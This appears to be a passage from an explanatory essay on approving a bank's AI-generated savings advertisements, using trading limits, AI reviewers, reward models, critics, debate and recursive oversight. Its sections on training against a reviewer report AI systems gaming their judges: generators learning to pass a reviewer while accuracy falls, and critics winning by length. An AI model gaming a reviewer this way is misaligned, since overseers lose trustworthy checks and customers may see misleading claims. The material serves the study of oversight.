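Some limits should hold a variant for review instead of blocking it. The phrase "our best rate" might be accurate, for example, so the system could hold any variant that contains it until the officer has read it. FINRA's proposal would similarly let brokers reserve a principal's approval for riskier messages. The officer should have to enter a reason before releasing a held variant, because a single "OK" button would encourage the same habitual clicking that failed at Citigroup.

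The bank also needs to decide in advance when to use the stop button. It might stop the campaign if an employee finds one misleading advertisement among the 50 that customers have seen most. Customers will already have read that advertisement, but if each variant has an identifier like those in India, the bank can find the people who opened accounts after seeing it and correct the mistake.

On a platform such as Meta's, the bank would depend on someone else's software to count views and enforce these limits. By the standard of the US market access rule, only the bank would have to be able to change the limits. An advertiser lacks that control if AI features it has disabled come back on. The bank could ask the platform for a contractual commitment, or it could upload only variants that its staff had approved and refuse any feature that alters them.

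### Where the comparison breaks down

A computer can check almost instantly and correctly whether an order's price times its quantity exceeds a limit. But whether an advertisement misleads depends on what readers will take it to mean. Like the constraint on the optimizer, a rule requiring the words "six months" wherever a variant mentions 4 percent would miss some misleading variants. It would also block some accurate ones, such as "4% until June, then 1%" for someone who opens an account in December, when the campaign starts.

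ESMA notes that some market participants use generative AI to produce trading signals. However the AI reaches its decision, the result is still an order with a price and a quantity, and ordinary software can check both against the limits. Limits are harder to apply to the bank's generator because it produces a sentence, and the software would have to judge the sentence itself.

Trading limits don't show that an order is correct either, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock let through enormous orders that nobody wanted. But a limit on size reduces the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices the mistake. Limits on views and spending do this equally well for advertisements, so size limits are the best part of the trading rules for the bank to copy. Barring certain claims is much less reliable because software has to recognize what is wrong.

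Trading firms also set many of their limits according to how much risk they are willing to take. The bank should instead base its limit of 20,000 views on how much a misleading advertisement could harm customers, because customers would bear most of the loss.

Trading orders can also do harm without breaking any limit. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others believe there is more demand than there is. Each order may have an ordinary price and size, so checking orders one at a time would miss the manipulation, which lies in the trader's purpose and the pattern of the orders.

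European law requires firms, under Article 17, to prevent erroneous orders and also to make sure that nobody can use their systems for market abuse. To detect abuse, RTS 6 requires a separate surveillance system that covers every order and can replay past trading. Its alerts may come as late as the next trading day, whereas those for disorderly trading must come within five seconds. Staff have to investigate the alerts, and the FCA found firms where a few people had to handle a large number. It also found that some firms considered the risk of misconduct more thoroughly after trading than when they tested their algorithms.

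The bank could have a similar problem even if every variant was accurate. One variant might emphasize the 4 percent rate and explain the later drop in its last line, while another explains the drop in its headline. If the optimizer shows a customer the first variant twelve times and the second once, the customer may remember only the higher rate. Each advertisement would pass if checked on its own, so someone at the bank would have to examine what individual customers saw over several weeks to notice the problem.

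A firm's approval of an algorithm therefore covers, even inside the limits, only orders from the version it tested, working as intended and for a lawful purpose. In the savings campaign, a manager who signs the limits allows the bank to show unread advertisements up to 20,000 times. If one of them promises a permanent 4 percent, the manager has limited how many people will see that promise but has not authorized it.

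## Approving with the help of AI reviewers

A language model can try to judge whether an advertisement is misleading, unlike a limit on views or spending. The bank could give the model the account's conditions, have it check all 10,000 variants, and ask the compliance officer to read only those it flags.

Using AI to help people supervise AI is a central idea in scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the problem of limited human judgment with a robot that cleans an office. The best test of its work would be how happy the user is after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Developers have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by hiding a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful evaluations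 with frequent use of an imperfect substitute that a system could learn from them.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, says people need such methods because frequent evaluation is expensive and some work is too complex to evaluate easily. The bank's problem is mostly expense, since the officer can judge one advertisement in a minute. Most experiments on AI reviewers involve harder material, such as mathematics or unfamiliar science, so their error rates do not apply directly to advertisements.

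### Reading 293 advertisements instead of 10,000

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95 of the 100 misleading variants and wrongly flags 2 percent (198) of the 9,900 accurate ones. The officer then has 293 variants to read, which takes just under five hours instead of 167, and five misleading variants go out unread.

About a third of the flagged variants are misleading, compared with 1 percent of the whole batch, so the officer is no longer searching for something rare. But if the officer mistakenly cleared one in ten of the 95, the number of misleading variants reaching customers would roughly triple.

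The five that the AI missed could also reach many people. If they have the same advantage in clicks as in the earlier calculation, the chance that one of them is the highest-scoring variant is about one in six. The officer should therefore read the top scorers even if the AI reviewer passed them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of labor at Google DeepMind. Their AI rater searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. It rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the majority. The AI alone judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6 percent correctly. But for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the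 human ratings for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that the system never passed to a person because the AI was confident. The bank can use an AI reviewer's confidence to help decide what the officer reads, but doing so will not uncover the errors the reviewer makes confidently.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when the human raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As the raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that pointed more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

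The bank could likewise show the officer an advertisement's words about the interest rate beside the account's conditions, without the AI's verdict. The officer would still know that the AI had flagged everything in the queue, unless the bank mixed in some variants that the AI had passed.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model extends human judgments from a sample to the whole batch. To train one, the bank would show the officer pairs of advertisements and record which of each pair he or she preferred. The model gives every advertisement a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the officer's choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that the officer prefers A to B is:

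1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If A's score is two points higher, the model predicts that the officer will choose it 88 percent of the time. At a minute per advertisement, the officer would take about 17 hours to compare 500 pairs, and the model could then score all 10,000 variants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that developers can use such scores to pick the best of several outputs or to train the model that writes them. Meta's AdLlama worked this way, except that its reward model learned from clicks.

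The officer has approved at most the choices in the 500 comparisons. The model applies those choices, including any mistakes, to other advertisements. If the officer tends to overlook a missing condition, the model will learn not to mark down advertisements that omit it. Comparisons also rank advertisements without setting a pass mark. The better of two advertisements may still be misleading, so someone has to read advertisements with different scores and decide what the pass mark should be.

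### Critics and debaters

In critique, an AI points out possible faults and a judge decides whether they are real. The officer can check an objection such as "this leaves out the six-month condition" in a few seconds, whereas a score gives the officer nothing to check.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Results were also mixed when 45 scientists assessed AI and human criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human review. But the AI's individual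 criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews repeated one another far more than human reviews did.

In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger models' solutions to coding problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

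The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the bank can test both conditions before it relies on a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so the bank may not need long exchanges.

Sharing an AI critique can also make reviewers' judgments less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are not enough to show why the ratings were closer, but one likely reason is that they all read the same selection of problems. If four bank employees sign after reading one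 AI critique, the bank should not count that as four independent reviews.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its supporters expect refuting a lie to be easier than telling a convincing one. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

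In the basic version, participants picked the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterward. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be chance, but participants became more confident. If a bank's AI reviewer explains only why an advertisement is acceptable, the people approving it may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

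Even after a debate, people were right about six times in ten, on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate added less because the AI judges already had most of the facts.

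A full debate of this kind contains up to 600 words, so it takes longer to read than most advertisements. The officer might use debates to settle a few doubtful cases among the 293, but not to review the whole batch.

### Helpers that check other helpers

In recursive assistance, people first check an AI helper on work they can judge. They then use it to check harder work or a more capable helper, which can check even harder work.

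Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well this might work as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's score in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

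1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

The researchers then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0 percent for finding sabotage in code, and 9.4 percent for stopping an AI's escape in a simulation. They were lower for larger gaps.

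Adding helpers does not always improve the odds, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable system 85 percent of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on either side. An overseer facing a system 400 points ahead wins 36 percent of the time. With one intermediate helper, each of the two steps succeeds 64 percent of the time, and both succeed 41 percent of the time. With two helpers, all three steps succeed 38 percent of the time.

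The percentages suggest that a reviewer's record with one generator may not hold for a more capable one. They do not predict how the bank's reviewer would perform, because the models in these games were trying to win, whereas the bank's generator is not trying to deceive anyone. The bank should test the reviewer again when it changes either the reviewer or the generator.

### When fewer flags mean more errors

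The figure of five missed variants depends on whether the generator and the reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose the generator produces 40 of the 100 misleading variants because it treats "introductory rate" as a rate that new customers keep for as long as they stay. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, it might catch only ten of those 40. If it catches 57 of the other 60, 33 misleading variants get through.

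Training the generator to pass the reviewer could be worse. The generator would learn to avoid misleading phrases that the reviewer catches and accurate phrases that it wrongly flags, but not misleading phrases that it misses. The last row of the table shows the result if the trained generator still produces 100 misleading variants, and the reviewer catches ten of them and wrongly flags only 50 accurate ones.

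| Case | Misleading variants caught | Accurate variants flagged | Officer reads | Misleading variants let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 95 | 198 | 293 | 5 |
| Shared misunderstanding | 67 | 198 | 265 | 33 |
| Generator trained to pass | 10 | 50 | 60 | 90 |

As the campaign gets worse, fewer variants are flagged and the officer has less to read. A manager who saw only the number of flagged variants might conclude that the generator had improved.

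Several studies have found AI models making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate. Using a different type of AI reviewer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

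A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, it preferred the version made with feedback 67.6 percent of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that version 80.8 percent of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer in ability to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version made with feedback only 54.6 percent of the time. Much of the benefit of a separate reviewer seems to depend on the reviewer being considerably more capable than the generator.

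The bank could add a second AI reviewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model's miss rate is m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss with probability:

m<sup>2</sup> + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If m is 5 percent and there is no correlation, two reviewers would both miss only 0.25 of the bank's 100 misleading variants on average. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss about two. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models of the same family when the researchers judged claims by reading the models' internal activity. For models of different families, it averaged 0.26, so two such reviewers would still both miss about 1.5 of the bank's misleading variants.

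In the experiments, mixing model families made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The bank would do better to choose the most accurate second reviewer than to choose one because it comes from a different maker. A second reviewer would still help, though it could also flag up to another 198 accurate variants.

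### Training against a reviewer

An early experiment suggested that training on human approval can make errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to write programs and answer questions about stories, using automated scores in place of human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the correctness of the outputs. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

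A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these numbers. They found that the reward model scoring the answers had never seen the stories. The model in training had seen only their openings, which in at least 86 percent of cases contained too little information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

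When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one version of the experiment, did not repeat the human study, and still consider the general risk real. The original result is still a useful warning about reviewers that cannot check the facts. An AI reviewer that sees the bank's advertisements but not the account's conditions would have the same problem, and training on its verdicts would reward whatever sounded plausible.

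*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though with an AI judge. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solutions. They did not use the correct answers in training, but they had them and could check the solutions against them. After a while, the share of correct solutions fell while the rewards kept rising.

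The researchers then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The judge's longer-lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

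The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation. If the bank trained a critic, it would have to measure both how many misleading advertisements the critic caught and how many accurate ones it got rejected.

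The safest course for the bank is to keep the reviewer's verdicts out of the generator's training. If the bank needs an AI reviewer for training, it should use a different one to approve the finished batch, though both may still miss some of the same problems.

### Whose approval it is

Suppose the officer writes a one-page standard for the AI reviewer, reads the 293 flagged variants, removes the 95 misleading ones and signs for the rest. Nobody at the bank has read the 9,707 variants that the AI passed.

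One view is that the officer approved the standard and the AI only applied it. Constitutional AI, a training method, similarly uses written principles to guide AI-generated feedback. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites this method as evidence that "principles can substitute for continuous human judgment".

This view works well for a precise standard. If the page requires any variant that mentions 4 percent to include the words "for six months", two careful reviewers would almost always agree on which variants pass. So the officer's decision determines the result, as a president's decision would if he pardoned everyone who had served ten years for a certain offense.

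The opposing view is that the officer has delegated the judgment itself. A standard such as "no variant may mislead an ordinary saver" does not determine whether "our best rate for new savers" is acceptable. Someone has to decide what an ordinary saver would take the phrase to mean, and the AI made that decision for the 9,707 variants that passed.

The second view describes the bank's campaign better. A standard precise enough to apply without judgment would let through some misleading variants. For instance, "Earn 4 percent, with no fees for six months" contains the required words but applies them to the fees. The language model was there to catch such variants. The officer can reduce the judgment involved by adding examples and rules to the page, but cannot remove it without losing much of the benefit of using the model.

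Authorization can be valid even when the person giving it delegates the judgment. A manager can let a deputy approve advertisements without seeing each one. Unlike a deputy, an AI reviewer cannot lose a job or a license for approving carelessly. That is a good reason to keep a person or a company responsible for the result, but the officer may still be able to rely on the reviewer.

Similarly, FINRA says in Notice 26-14 that AI tools can be part of a firm's system for reviewing communications if the firm has vetted, tested and monitored them, and that the firm remains fully responsible. It also asks firms how they use AI to review or approve communications. FINRA is exploring AI for its own reviews too. If a firm and FINRA used similar models, shared blind spots might lead both to pass the same misleading claim.

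Neither view implies that the officer authorized the five misleading variants that got through, because they break the standard and the officer did not permit the reviewer to make exceptions. The views differ on the 9,702 accurate variants that nobody read. If the officer approved a standard, those variants only have to meet it to count as authorized. If the officer delegated judgment, the officer also needs good reason to trust the reviewer's judgment.

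### Checking the reviewer

The bank can test the reviewer on advertisements that people have already classified. It needs to measure separately how many misleading variants the reviewer catches and how many accurate ones it flags, because overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In the original estimate, the reviewer classifies about 98 percent of the variants correctly, but a useless reviewer that passed everything would classify about 99 percent correctly.

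If the AI reviewer caught 95 of 100 misleading test advertisements, its true catch rate could be between about 89 and 98 percent. The test advertisements, like the errors planted for a human reviewer, should resemble the generator's mistakes, including any that come from a misunderstanding the generator and the AI reviewer share.

The bank also needs someone outside the marketing department to read a sample of the variants that the reviewer passed, because the flagged ones don't show what it missed. A random sample of 300 would have about a one in seven chance of including at least one misleading variant under the original estimate, a 64 percent chance with the shared misunderstanding, and a 94 percent chance with the generator trained to pass. A five-hour audit would therefore probably reveal a serious failure, but it could not confirm that only five misleading variants remained.

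Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that needs no human classifications. The auditor asks the AI reviewer about two statements, exactly one of which must be true. For example, the bank might ask whether an advertisement mentions that the rate will fall, and separately whether it omits this. A reviewer that says yes to both has made a mistake, and the auditor can tell without reading the advertisement. But passing the check doesn't show that a reviewer is reliable, because one that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one also gives consistent answers.

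Finally, people need a way to appeal the AI reviewer's decisions to someone who can overrule it. A customer or a competitor might report an advertisement that the AI passed. The person hearing the appeal should read the advertisement and the account's conditions, and be able to withdraw every variant with the same fault. Asking the same AI to check again would not be enough, because it might repeat its mistake.

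The bank should not treat a lack of appeals as proof that the reviewer works, because appeals, like complaints, may not arrive until the campaign is over.
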